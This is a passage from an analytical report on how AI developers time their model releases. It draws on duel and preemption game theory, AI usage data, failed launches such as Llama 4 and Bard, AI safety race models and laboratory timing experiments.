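*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, suggests that some leads last much longer. It groups users by the month they first used a model and tracks how many stay active. Most groups shrink quickly, but about 40 percent of the users who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than in later groups.

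The study calls this the "Cinderella Glass Slipper" effect. Some customers have a task that no existing model can do, and they try each new model on it. When one works, they build their systems around it and have little reason to switch when a rival catches up. If this is common, being first is valuable and the reward for second place is small.

However, the study did not separately identify which model first solved each customer's task. It inferred this from users staying, so the same data cannot also show that being first made them stay. Early users may simply be more committed than later ones. The study's most extreme example, GPT-4o Mini, also doesn't fit the explanation well, because it was a small, cheap model and not OpenAI's most capable one. Its first users may have stayed for the price. Even in the two successful groups, about 60 percent of users were no longer active by the fifth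 month.

A model can also attract heavy use without a loyal first group. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had no such group, yet the study's figures imply that it processed about two thirds as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its average price was about a thirteenth of Claude's, so it brought in about 5 percent as much money. Google designed Flash to be cheap rather than to match Claude, but the comparison shows that an estimate of r can depend heavily on whether it uses tokens or revenue.

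### What failed launches have cost

In February 2023, Google introduced its chatbot Bard with a promotional video that contained a factual error. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, reported that Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in one day, as its shares fell by as much as 9 percent. They also described a disappointing company event and worries that Google was falling behind Microsoft. The $100 billion therefore reflects both the error and investors' new view of how far behind Google was, and only the loss from the error belongs in k.

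Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 did more lasting damage. Meta had entered a special version of Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. According to *Why Llama 4 is a disaster*, a blog post by the company Codersera, that version briefly ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public came about 32nd. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, said Meta had slighted its community by not releasing the version it used in its marketing. Meta denied training its models on the test questions and blamed bugs from a fast rollout. Codersera also cites a later interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the results had been "fudged a little bit".

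Maverick did not win a loyal group of early users either, according to *State of AI*. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) relayed a report that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in the same family, until at least the autumn and that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay* reported that Meta then split its AI organisation in two, after several key engineers had left. Codersera found that Meta had still not released Behemoth by April 2026.

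It is hard to estimate how much the botched launch of Llama 4 hurt Meta. Codersera says Meta spent about $14 billion to bring in Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, to lead its AI work. But that money also bought Meta a large stake in Scale AI, and Meta might have wanted Wang even if Llama 4 had done well. The staff departures and the reorganisation hurt Meta too, but they may have resulted from slow technical progress that would have hurt it anyway.

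Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 but did not release it on time, reportedly because its coding ability fell short of the company's expectations. When news of a delay of several months came out on 16 July, Alphabet's shares closed down 4.4 percent, according to StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026). This penalty for waiting has the opposite effect to k, because it gives a developer that has already promised a model a reason to release it before it is ready. The delay did not end doubts about Google's progress. In October, The Star's *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026) reported that some employees thought Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were improving faster than Google's.

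Astra had launch problems as well, but they seem to have done OpenAI little harm. The AI Downside reported that most paying ChatGPT subscribers could not use the model on the first day, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy" rollout. OpenAI gave subscribers extra usage for each day they waited. Astra still took the largest reported share of spending on Ramp within weeks. Customers appear to forgive a clumsy release much more readily than a weak model, though one case is not enough to establish this.

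These failures were public, so they were not silent misses. A training run that fails inside a company uses up computing power and staff time but does not embarrass anyone in front of customers. Public failures may therefore make developers test a system longer before revealing it, but not start training later. Llama 4 also suggests that a developer with a disappointing model can present its best results and hope that nobody checks them. The duel leaves out this option because a marksman cannot pass off a miss as a hit.

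### Which rewards the data can measure

The value of second place, r, matters most of the three quantities, and the evidence barely constrains it. Some customers buy from several developers, which suggests that second place is worth something, but some applications use only one model, which suggests that it may be worth little for a particular task. With three developers, the threshold is 36 percent if r is 0.2 and 80 percent if r is 0.8. A developer that waits until success is likely could be acting as the duel predicts when r is large, or could just be cautious.

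The launches show that a public failure can hurt a developer, but not how large the loss is compared with the prize, so they don't give a value for k. Share prices don't give one either, because they also reflect what investors learn about a company's technology. Outsiders don't know how much a private failure hurts a developer, and in most cases they don't know that it happened. If k were 0.5, the threshold with three developers would be 42 percent.

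Nobody has measured c either, since that would require knowing what each developer would have earned if all of them had failed. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses OpenRouter's public data on 249 models to examine the closely related question of whether new models take users from existing ones or expand the market. Unless c is large, it matters less than r. The three-developer threshold falls only from 28 percent in a market of first-time buyers to 25 percent in one where the winner takes every new customer from a rival. A price war would have a bigger effect, since a consolation prize of 0.8 would lower the threshold to 16 percent. A price war is hard to rule out, because Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent in a single month.

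The best evidence on r would be revenue records that follow individual customers before and after a second developer matches the first. OpenAI and Anthropic each have the records of their own sales, and Ramp and OpenRouter can see their own customers' spending on both.

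## Theory of duels and races in which rivals see something

AI developers hide much, but not all, of their work from one another. A partial signal is incomplete information about a rival's progress or plans that arrives before the rival's reveal. Learning that a rival has tried and failed can give a developer a reason to wait, while learning that a rival is close to success gives it a reason to hurry.

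### When everyone hears the shots

As the example of Ann and Ben showed, a player who misses in a noisy duel is certain to lose. Suppose Ann has a chance p of hitting and Ben has a chance q. If Ann fires now, she wins with probability p. If Ben fires first, she wins if he misses, which has probability 1 − q. She should therefore wait while p + q is below 1 and fire once it is above 1. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so both plan to fire when their chances add up to 1.

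For equally skilled players, the best moment to fire comes when each has a 50 percent chance of hitting. If Ann is a better shot than Ben, it might come when she has a 60 percent chance and he has a 40 percent chance. She then wins 60 percent of the duels no matter who fires first.

In the classic silent duel, the earliest shots come when the chance of hitting is only one third. In a noisy duel, where players hear each other's shots, firing that early is too dangerous. The late shots disappear too, because nobody plans to wait beyond an even chance, and the average hit chance of a planned shot is 50 percent in both games. In the standard game without a consolation prize, the median shot even comes slightly earlier in the noisy duel, at a hit chance of 0.50 rather than 0.54. The main difference is that silent shots are spread over a wide range of distances, while equal players in a noisy duel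 all plan to fire at the same moment.

The same reasoning works for several players with no consolation prize. If one of three players fires and misses, the other two remain in a two-player noisy duel, which each wins half the time. If the first shot has a hit chance of p, the player who fires it wins with probability p, and each of the others wins with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal when p is one third. With n players, the first shot comes at a hit chance of 1/n, which is a little later than in the silent duel, at 0.33 instead of 0.28 with three players and 0.25 instead of 0.22 with four.

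Play after the first shot differs much more from the silent game. If the first of three players misses, the other two hold their fire until their chance of hitting reaches one half, so a public failure should produce a lull. Somebody almost always succeeds, because the last player left can walk right up to the target before firing, whereas three silent players all miss in 15 percent of contests. Duplicate successes also disappear, because the first hit ends the game.

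### When rivals may not hear the shot

*A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists* (Teraoka, 1979) solves a game that lies between the silent and noisy duels. An umpire gives each of two duelists a gun that may or may not have a silencer, and neither duelist knows whether their own gun or their rival's has one.

Let s be the chance that a shot is silent. In Teraoka's solution for equally skilled duelists, neither fires until the chance of a hit reaches (2 − s)/(4 − s). This threshold is one half when every shot is audible, one third when every shot is silent, and 43 percent when half of them are silent. In that last case the duelists still choose when to fire at random, but from a narrower range than in the fully silent duel. Three quarters of the shots come before the hit chance reaches 51 percent, compared with 58 percent in the silent duel.

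A few leaks therefore make little difference. If rivals hear one shot in ten, the threshold rises from 33 to 35 percent. Once they hear more than three shots in seven, the threshold is closer to the noisy duel's than to the silent duel's.

A developer that keeps secrets better than its rival has an advantage. If one duelist's gun is certain to be silent and the other's is certain to be audible, both may start firing once their chance of hitting reaches 45 percent. The duelist with the silent gun wins about ten more duels in every hundred than the other.

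In other models, detection is uncertain. In *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* (Sweat, 1971), Red can always see Blue, but Blue detects Red only at some random distance, and Red does not know when this happens. Each step forward improves Red's aim but makes it more likely that Blue is already aiming back.

*Games of Timing with Detection Uncertainty and Numerical Estimates* (Bednarz, Muench and colleagues, 2019) studies a military version in which a vehicle has one chance to refuel on its route and an opponent tries to stop it with an obstacle. Uncertain detection has no single effect on timing, even within this model. In the main example, where each side may fail to detect the other, the best plan for both is to act as soon as they detect their opponent, not at a random time as in the silent duel. Changing one number in the payoffs brought random timing back, and neither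 side then acted before 56 percent of the range.

### When rivals can see progress

Unlike a duelist, a developer with a working system can no longer miss, but it must choose between showing the system now and improving it first, at the risk that a rival goes first. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) analyses this choice for two firms in a patent race.

Each firm's innovation starts with no value and improves in jumps that arrive at random. Only that firm sees its improvements. A firm can patent what it has at any time, which ends the race and leaves the rival worse off than if the rival had patented first. Each firm therefore needs a threshold value at which it stops improving the innovation and files for a patent.

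While the race continues, a firm knows only that its rival has not yet reached the threshold. It estimates the rival's position as the distribution of values the rival could have reached by that date, cut off at the threshold. Early on, most of that distribution lies far below the threshold, so the rival is unlikely to file for a patent soon. As time passes, more of it lies just below the threshold, so the rival's next improvement is more likely to make it file. Both firms respond by lowering their thresholds, so the longer a race lasts, the less valuable an innovation they are willing to patent.

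This effect can be large. Suppose improvements arrive once a year on average and each adds an average of 1 unit of value. A unit of income next year is worth 10 percent less than one today, continuing the research costs nothing, and a beaten firm gets nothing. A firm without rivals would wait until its innovation reached a threshold of 10 units, because a year's delay would then lose as much value as the expected improvement would add. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's equations, a firm with a hidden rival has a threshold that starts at almost exactly 10 and falls during the race towards 0.9, the right threshold for a firm that expects its rival to file after one more improvement.

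If the firms can see each other's progress, the threshold for filing falls. Suppose both planned to file when their innovations were worth 10 units, and one reached 9. The other would see that it was about to lose and file first, even with a much less valuable innovation. The leader would expect this and file earlier still, and the same reasoning would keep lowering the threshold. In the example, at least one firm files by the time their two innovations are worth 1.8 units in total. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy slows disclosure because neither firm can tell when the other is about to file.

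They suggest that growing industrial espionage may help explain why American patenting accelerated from the mid-1980s. This is weak evidence for the theory, since the law also became more favourable to patent holders then, and they present espionage as a further cause alongside the legal change. They also point out that mechanical and chemical firms file many patents that attract few citations, while computer firms file fewer patents that attract more. Researchers in a mature field can probably guess what their rivals are close to achieving, so this pattern fits the theory too, but fields differ in many other ways.

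The result implies that an AI developer should reveal its system sooner after getting it to work, and in a less polished state, if a leak shows that a rival has a similar system working. In a long race, a developer should also accept a less polished system as time goes on, even if it hears nothing about its rivals.

### Breakthroughs hidden until publication

Scientists face the same choice when they have an idea that nobody else seems to have published. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models two researchers who each privately have a breakthrough at a random time and decide how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but the other researcher may publish first and take the credit.

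When the two researchers are equally able, the game has a unique equilibrium. When one tends to make discoveries faster, that researcher also lets ideas mature for longer, because the slower rival is less likely to have had the same idea yet. If AI developers behave the same way, the leader should wait longer between success and reveal, and a developer that is behind should publish as soon as it has something to show.

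Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, used a similar model to estimate how much fear of preemption shortens research. They fitted it to summary figures from the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s. In the fitted model, the socially optimal research time was 43 percent longer than the time firms took, and the innovations firms patented had 62 percent of the social value of the optimal ones. Both estimates depend on how quickly a new seed variety gains value during research. Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe this, so they chose growth rates that made the model match the industry's research times and returns.

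The number of rivals affected welfare more than the strength of patents did. With the number of firms held constant, weaker patents improved welfare by only 5 percent. When patents were weak enough that only two of the four firms could stay in business, the improvement was 46 percent. This agrees with the silent duel, in which extra rivals also make players act earlier.

### Hidden failures

A rival's failure in research may mean that the project cannot work for anyone, whereas a player's miss in the silent duel doesn't affect anyone else's accuracy. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2021) models two players considering the same project, which is either good for both or bad for both. Investing has a fixed cost and pays off only if the project is good and the player is the first to invest.

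Each player tests the project before investing. If the project is bad, a test will eventually fail, and a player who sees a failure drops out. If the project is good, the tests never fail, so each player becomes more confident over time. The question is what changes when the players can see each other's failures.

In one of their examples, the project has an even chance of being good, and investing costs 70 percent of the prize. Investing is therefore worthwhile only if a player is at least 70 percent sure that the project is good. If the project is bad, each player's tests produce an average of 0.8 failures a year. When failures are public, both players invest after about 0.53 years. When failures are private, neither invests before 1.06 years, and half of the planned investment dates are later than about 1.7 years.

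Part of this delay occurs because players who see only their own tests learn half as fast. The rest comes from what economists call the winner's curse. A player about to invest notices that its rival has not invested. The rival may just be waiting, but it may also have seen a failure and dropped out, so being first is a bad sign. The player therefore waits for more evidence from its own tests.

To separate the two causes, Bobtcheff and colleagues compared private tests with public ones that work at half the speed, so that each player sees the same number of failures either way. In the example, players with the slower public tests would both invest after 1.06 years. With private tests, 1.06 years is the earliest possible investment date, so the winner's curse must account for any delay beyond it.

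Sharing failures lets the players learn sooner that a project is bad, but it also makes them rush to invest, and in equilibrium their expected profit is zero whether or not failures are shared. A regulator who worries about bad investments more than the players do would prefer failures to stay private, because the players then wait longer to invest. Making failures public is more likely to be the better policy if the runner-up receives a substantial prize, because that weakens the rush.

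This appears to contradict the noisy duel, where public misses delay the earliest shots. But a duelist's miss shows only that this player is out, so the survivor can take more time. In the investment game, a failure shows that the project is bad, so a player who would have heard of any failure can take a rival's silence as good news about the project. Whether publicity speeds up or slows down AI developers may therefore depend on the kind of failure. Rivals learn nothing about their own chances when a training run fails because of a faulty cluster of chips, but they learn a lot when a new training method turns out not to work at large scale.

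Silence from a rival can also encourage a developer to persist. *Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) studies firms that each have private information about whether an invention is feasible and choose when to give up. A rival that is still working must have had some reason for optimism, so each firm stays in partly because the other does. When one quits, the other learns how doubtful its rival was, and may quit immediately and regret not quitting sooner. Firms with different costs can therefore abandon a line of research at almost the same time.

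Moscarini and Squintani give the example of "fifth generation" computers, a type of highly parallel machine. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe took up the idea in the 1980s and dropped it in the early 1990s. But the few machines they built had also failed commercially, and these public failures could explain the joint exit without any private information.

### AI races in which teams trade safety for speed

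Researchers have mostly used formal models of AI races to study how information affects safety. These models are also relevant to timing, because a team that skips precautions usually does so to finish sooner.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its system then works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

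In a race among n teams, none of which knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety slightly is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and μ is how much capability matters to winning. If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. Teams are therefore less cautious when there are more of them or when enmity is greater. They are more cautious when μ is larger, because capability then decides the race and reducing safety gains little.

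Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability, and finally let every team know all the capabilities. With three teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 3, their formulas give a chance of disaster of zero when no team knows any capabilities, 25 percent when each team knows only its own, and 40 percent when all capabilities are public. In the public case, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is and can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. When capabilities are private, only weak teams, which seldom win, take large risks.

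The comparison between private and public information matters most for AI, since a developer presumably knows something about its own systems. Disaster can also be less likely when capabilities are public. With three teams and both e and μ equal to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 81 percent when capabilities are private and 75 percent when they are public.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) questions another of the model's assumptions, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In the paper's model, two states compete, and a small lead makes victory more likely but not certain. When capabilities become public, the states may discover that they are close together and cut corners, or that they are far apart and compete less. The first effect is stronger only when a small lead almost guarantees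 victory. In other races, public information is usually safer.

A leak about a rival's capability should hurry AI developers most when they are evenly matched and a small lead is worth a lot. If one developer is well ahead, the same leak could make both hurry less.

### AI races in which firms can stop or slow down

In two papers from 2026, firms can respond to each other over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. A more advanced technology is more profitable, but each advance may trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. At some point, the percentage that another month of development adds to a firm's profits is smaller than the chance of disaster in that month.

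If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where it would prefer to stop if it had nobody left to race. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If detection is slow, a firm that stops may fall behind for a long time before its rival reacts, so there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. With faster but imperfect detection, both eventually stop, but they go somewhat too far because each would like to stop second.

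Better detection does not always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that are unsure whether their rival is rational or would never stop. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Once detection is fast enough, that equilibrium returns.

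In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the firms can slow down, pause and start again, while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. The two main kinds of equilibrium are racing at full speed and pacing, in which the firms keep level with safety research. Only racing is possible when the risk is low, only pacing when it is high, and both in between. Pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different preemption game and reaches a bleaker result, in which even a larger catastrophe does not deter early deployment.

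Secrecy therefore delays disclosure in the patent race but speeds up development in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. These results are compatible because the firms face different decisions. In the patent race, a firm chooses when to show what it has, and secrecy protects it from a rival that would rush to publish first. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm chooses how fast to develop, and secrecy protects it if it stops cooperating. Developers that hide their progress could thus build faster and reveal later, which would widen the gap between the systems they have and the ones the public knows about. Neither model includes both decisions, so this is a conjecture.

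The table compares each kind of information with the case in which rivals lack it.

| What rivals can see | Effect on timing | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every shot, including misses | The earliest attempts come later, and the latest planned ones come sooner | A player who misses leaves the rival free to wait for a certain hit |
| Some of the shots | The earliest attempts come somewhat later | A miss may or may not alert the rival |
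| Progress on an unpublished innovation | Reveals come earlier | Each firm can see when the other is about to act and tries to go first |
| Failures that show a shared project is bad | Investment comes earlier | Players learn faster, and a rival's silence no longer suggests a hidden failure |
| A rival's doubts about feasibility | Firms may give up at different times instead of together | Nobody stays in because of a rival's imagined optimism |
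| Capabilities, when teams can trade safety for speed | More haste if the teams are close and a small lead decides the race; often less otherwise | The leader can afford only as much caution as its lead allows |
| A rival's decision to stop or slow down | Development usually stops sooner or goes more slowly | A firm that holds back can expect its rival to notice and do the same |

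## Laboratory experiments on when people move

All these theories assume that players can find the best time to act. Laboratory experiments can test this because the experimenter sets the odds and the rewards and decides what each player sees. Anyone studying real companies has to estimate all three.

### The first duel experiments

Rapoport, Kahan and Stein tested the silent duel itself in 1973. Alpern and Howard report in one sentence that ten pairs of people with equal accuracy played silent duels while the researchers systematically varied the number of bullets. They give no results, so their account does not show whether people fired earlier or later than in equilibrium, or whether they chose their distances at random. Rapoport's *Experimental Studies of Interactive Decisions* (1990) devotes three chapters to timing decisions of this kind.

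Even if the overall spread of shots matched the equilibrium, that would not prove people randomised. One person might always fire at a 35 percent chance of hitting, another at 45 percent and a third at 60 percent. Their combined shots could match the equilibrium even though each person would be easy to beat. A proper test has to follow each person through many duels and check whether their earlier shots help predict the next one.

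Kahan and Rapoport (1975), in *Decisions of Timing in Conflict Situations of Unequal Power Between Opponents*, studied noisy duels between players of unequal accuracy. Ten pairs of men each played 256 duels over two sessions, with different accuracies and numbers of bullets. The abstract does not state how well the theory predicted their play. A noisy duel with one bullet each has a definite best moment to fire, so it cannot show whether people randomise when they should.

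### How close people come to the best shot

In *First-Mover Advantage in Two-Sided Competitions* (2012), Ruffle and Volij had 288 students at Ben-Gurion University in Israel play noisy duels with up to 20 stages. The players took turns, one per stage, and could either fire or step forward. Each had one bullet, and a player who missed lost. Both could see a table of each other's chances of hitting at every stage. They chose in advance the stage at which they would fire, and only the earlier shot counted.

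As in the duel between Ann and Ben, a player should fire once the two players' chances of hitting add up to more than 1, even if the shot looks rash. In one of Ruffle and Volij's four tables, the second player should fire at stage 8 with only a 35 percent chance of hitting, because the rival would have a 72 percent chance at stage 9.

The students chose exactly the right stage 56 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random choice, and came within one stage of it 88 percent of the time. The share of correct choices rose by about one percentage point per duel within a series against the same opponent, and by another two points from one series to the next.

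Players also did better when they could stay in the same role. Ruffle and Volij tested four rules for deciding who went first in each duel. Players made the correct choice 61 to 63 percent of the time under the two rules that tended to keep them in one role, and 49 to 52 percent of the time under the two that made them switch often. Switching probably lowered their accuracy because they had to solve a different problem each time.

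The students also tended to delay their next shot after an opponent had planned to fire too late, and they delayed it further if the opponent had been at least two stages late. Delaying makes sense if the opponent is likely to be late again, but firing at the equilibrium stage was still best against the mix of choices that students actually made.

The theory predicted overall results better than individual choices. Each pair played a best-of-nine series, and the theory predicted that the player who went first in the opening duel would win 56.2 percent of the series. The actual figure was between 54.5 and 58.0 percent under all four rules. The two sides made mistakes about equally often, so these largely cancelled out. This check is fairly weak. If the other player had always fired one stage early to get the first shot in, the predicted figure would have been 62.1 percent, and Ruffle and Volij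 could clearly rule out that figure under only two of the four rules.

### Why one visible move sets off others

In a noisy duel, a public miss gives the other player a reason to wait. A public move can instead give others a reason to act sooner, when it shows that the time is right and still leaves something to win. Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) tested this in *Clock Games* with 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, who acted as traders in groups of six.

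Each trader held an asset whose price rose by 2 percent every period, or about every half second. At a random moment, the asset's true value stopped rising while the price kept rising. Each trader learned that the price had passed the true value only after a further random delay. The first three traders to sell received the price at the moment they sold, and the other three received only the true value. Traders therefore wanted to wait as long as possible while still being among the first three to sell.

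A trader who has just received the message does not know whether the others have received it too. If traders cannot see each other's sales, the best plan is to wait a fixed time after the message and then sell. When the messages are more spread out, traders find it harder to guess when the others will sell, and each should wait longer.

If sales are visible, the first one should start a rush. The remaining traders, including any who have not received the message, learn from it that the price is above the true value. Five traders are then competing for the two places left. Anyone who waits for a higher price risks losing a place to someone who sells now, so all five should sell at once.

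Brunnermeier and Morgan ran three versions. Messages could take up to 90 periods to arrive in two versions and up to 50 in the third. The table gives average results, in periods, for the last 25 of the 45 rounds.

| | Slow messages, hidden sales | Fast messages, hidden sales | Slow messages, visible sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's wait after the message: predicted | 23 | 5 | 14 |
| First seller's wait after the message: observed | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
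| Gap between first and second sales: predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between first and second sales: observed | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sales: predicted | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Gap between second and third sales: observed | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

Sales clustered when participants could see them, with the second coming about two seconds after the first, compared with nearly 12 seconds when sales were hidden. But even when sales were hidden, the gap between the second and third fell by almost half when messages arrived faster. A cluster of AI releases could likewise reflect a shared opportunity, such as a new generation of chips.

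The first seller in a group waited almost the same time whether or not sales were visible, although the theory predicted a much shorter wait when they were. Both waits were much shorter than predicted, partly because the first seller is usually one of the group's least patient members. The traders who had planned to wait longest often never sold, so their plans went unrecorded.

Brunnermeier and Morgan corrected for this in the two versions with hidden sales. They estimated that traders planned to wait about 17 periods with slow messages and 11 with fast ones, while the theory predicted 23 and 5. Traders therefore planned shorter waits when messages were fast, as predicted, but the reduction was only about a third of the predicted size.

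Some traders sold before receiving any message. In more than one in ten rounds with slow messages, three traders had sold before the true value stopped rising. Early selling was more common when the price had been rising for a long time. The theory gives no reason for elapsed time to matter, and Brunnermeier and Morgan suggest that traders may have locked in their gains once the price was high enough to satisfy them. In an earlier version of the paper, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2006) noted that some people consistently moved earlier than others.

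Such mistakes make a visible move less informative. A trader who sees a sale cannot be sure the seller had received the message, and Brunnermeier and Morgan think this is why the rush was weaker than predicted. If AI developers sometimes launch too early, a rival's launch is also weak evidence that the time is right.

In pilot sessions where sales were hidden, traders listened for other people's mouse clicks to work out who was selling. The researchers then changed the software so that traders sold by moving the pointer over a button without clicking.

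The rush depends on later movers still having something to gain. If only the first seller had received the higher price, the round would have ended with that sale. A rush to match a rival's AI capability would therefore suggest that coming second has some value, and in the silent duel that value is a reason to delay the first attempt.

### Competition and the urge to move early

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) compared when 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, chose to invest when they played alone and in groups of three. A line on the screen showed the value of an investment, which started at 50 points and moved up or down by 3 percent every fifth of a second. The value tended to rise, but the investment could vanish at any moment. Each student had a private cost of between 50 and 80 points and could invest only when the value was above it. The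 first to invest earned the difference between the value and their cost, and the others earned nothing.

As in the silent duel, students playing in groups did not learn whether a rival had moved until the round was over. They played ten rounds alone, 25 in groups and then ten more alone. Half the students had an investment that tended to rise faster but was more likely to vanish.

The theory predicts that competition makes people invest much sooner. A student with a cost of 50 who plays alone should wait until the value reaches about 75 points in the version where the investment vanishes more often, and about 90 in the other. With two rivals, that student should invest by the time the value reaches 60 in either version.

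The median student playing alone invested at about 80 points in one version and 87 in the other. In groups, the median was about 66 or 67 in both versions, close to the prediction. Students playing alone mostly invested too early, so competition changed their behaviour less than it would have changed a perfectly patient investor's. Investment values rose when the students played alone again at the end, so the drop in the middle rounds was not just a result of practice.

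The student with the lowest cost in a group won about 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 percent of the time. A cost that rivals could not see therefore largely determined who moved first, much as the hidden card does in Blackwell's bluffing example.

The students followed a simpler rule than the best one. In equilibrium, those with higher costs should accept about one point less profit for every three points of extra cost. Instead, students seemed to aim for roughly the same profit whatever their cost. When Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to choices with more money at stake, the results came closer to the theory.

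The researchers estimate that the students' target profit also fell over the 25 rounds, from about 7 points to a little over 4 in one version and from about 8 to less than 3 in the other. The starting values almost exactly matched the equilibrium for players who always aim for the same profit, so the students moved away from that equilibrium with practice.

People can also move later than theory predicts. In an experiment by Fonseca and Müller, participants played pairs of firms, each announcing whether it would produce in the first or second of two periods. In theory, both firms should choose the first, but a substantial share of participants chose the second. Participants also produced different quantities than the theory predicts, so choosing the first period was no longer clearly best. Similarly, the best time to release an AI model could depend on how rivals price and market theirs afterwards.

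These experiments test parts of the silent duel separately. In Anderson and colleagues' game, people could lose an opportunity by waiting, but their attempts could not fail. The experiment compared having no rivals with having two, so it does not show whether a third or fourth rival would make people move earlier still. Brunnermeier and Morgan showed people each other's moves but not how close a rival was to moving, which leaves open whether seeing a rival's progress makes people reveal their own work earlier, as Hopenhayn and Squintani's patent race model predicts.

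### From students to companies

The stakes in these experiments were small. Ruffle and Volij paid about $2.90 for each series won. Even in one of the tables where mistakes cost more, a player who fired one stage too early or too late lost only about six cents on average in the first duel of a series and about 20 cents in a deciding duel. After allowing for practice, the researchers found that players did no better in the more important duels. But how players responded to the difference between six and 20 cents is a poor guide to how a company would treat a decision worth billions.

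In Anderson and colleagues' simulations, a player who always aimed for the same well-chosen profit earned only a fraction of a cent less per round than one who used the equilibrium strategy. The students therefore had little reason to look for a better rule. A company with more at stake could spend months analysing the same choice.

But companies get much less practice. Each of Ruffle and Volij's students played about 59 paid duels. Brunnermeier and Morgan left the first 20 rounds out of their main results because people's choices varied so much at the beginning. An AI developer doesn't get 20 practice launches, so the early rounds may be a better guide to its behaviour than the later ones.

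The students also knew the odds, which AI developers can only estimate. The experimenters regularly changed who played whom, which made it hard for players to build a reputation or an understanding with a rival. AI developers have faced many of the same competitors for years, so they may have learned one another's habits.

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to companies than their size. Competition made people act sooner, and making moves visible caused them to cluster. In both cases, the researchers could compare groups in otherwise similar conditions. These results don't support any particular threshold, such as the 28 percent for three silent duelists.

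An experiment with three-player silent duels could test that threshold directly. In theory, paying half the prize for each later success would raise the threshold to 53 percent. A change that large might be visible even if people made as many mistakes as Ruffle and Volij's students did.

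## Field studies of scientists, drug firms and online contests

Three fields outside AI keep unusually detailed records of real races. Structural biologists log the dates and quality of their work in a shared database, drug companies report the results of their trials, and the website Kaggle records every entry in its prediction contests. None of these races fully matches the silent duel.

| | Structural biology | Drug trials | Kaggle contests |
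|---|---|---|---|
| Are attempts hidden from rivals? | Yes, until publication | No, rivals usually hear of failures | No, scores appear at once |
| Does each player have one shot? | Roughly, since improving a structure usually means starting again | Roughly, for each drug | No, competitive teams average 40 entries |
| Can an attempt miss? | Yes, but the database contains only successes | Yes, often | An entry can score badly, but the team can try again |
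| Does the winner take everything? | No, the second team gets about four fifths as many citations | No, several drugs can share a market | Largely, since only the final ranking earns money |

### Rushing in structural biology

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow crystals of a protein, expose them to X-rays and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and refining the model more carefully improve the result, but they take time, and a rival may publish first.

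Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 first-time structures from the Protein Data Bank, where most journals require authors to deposit their results. They estimated each project's potential by predicting its citations from facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They counted a project as competitive if a second team had deposited a structure of the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public.

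They measured speed as the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, which leaves out the often slow work of growing crystals. Their quality index combines the level of detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data held back for testing, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. The database calculates or checks these measures itself, so scientists cannot inflate them.

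Hill and Stein's model predicts that important projects attract more scientists, who then hurry because they are more likely to have a rival. The silent duel has a fixed number of players, so a larger prize cannot attract more of them.

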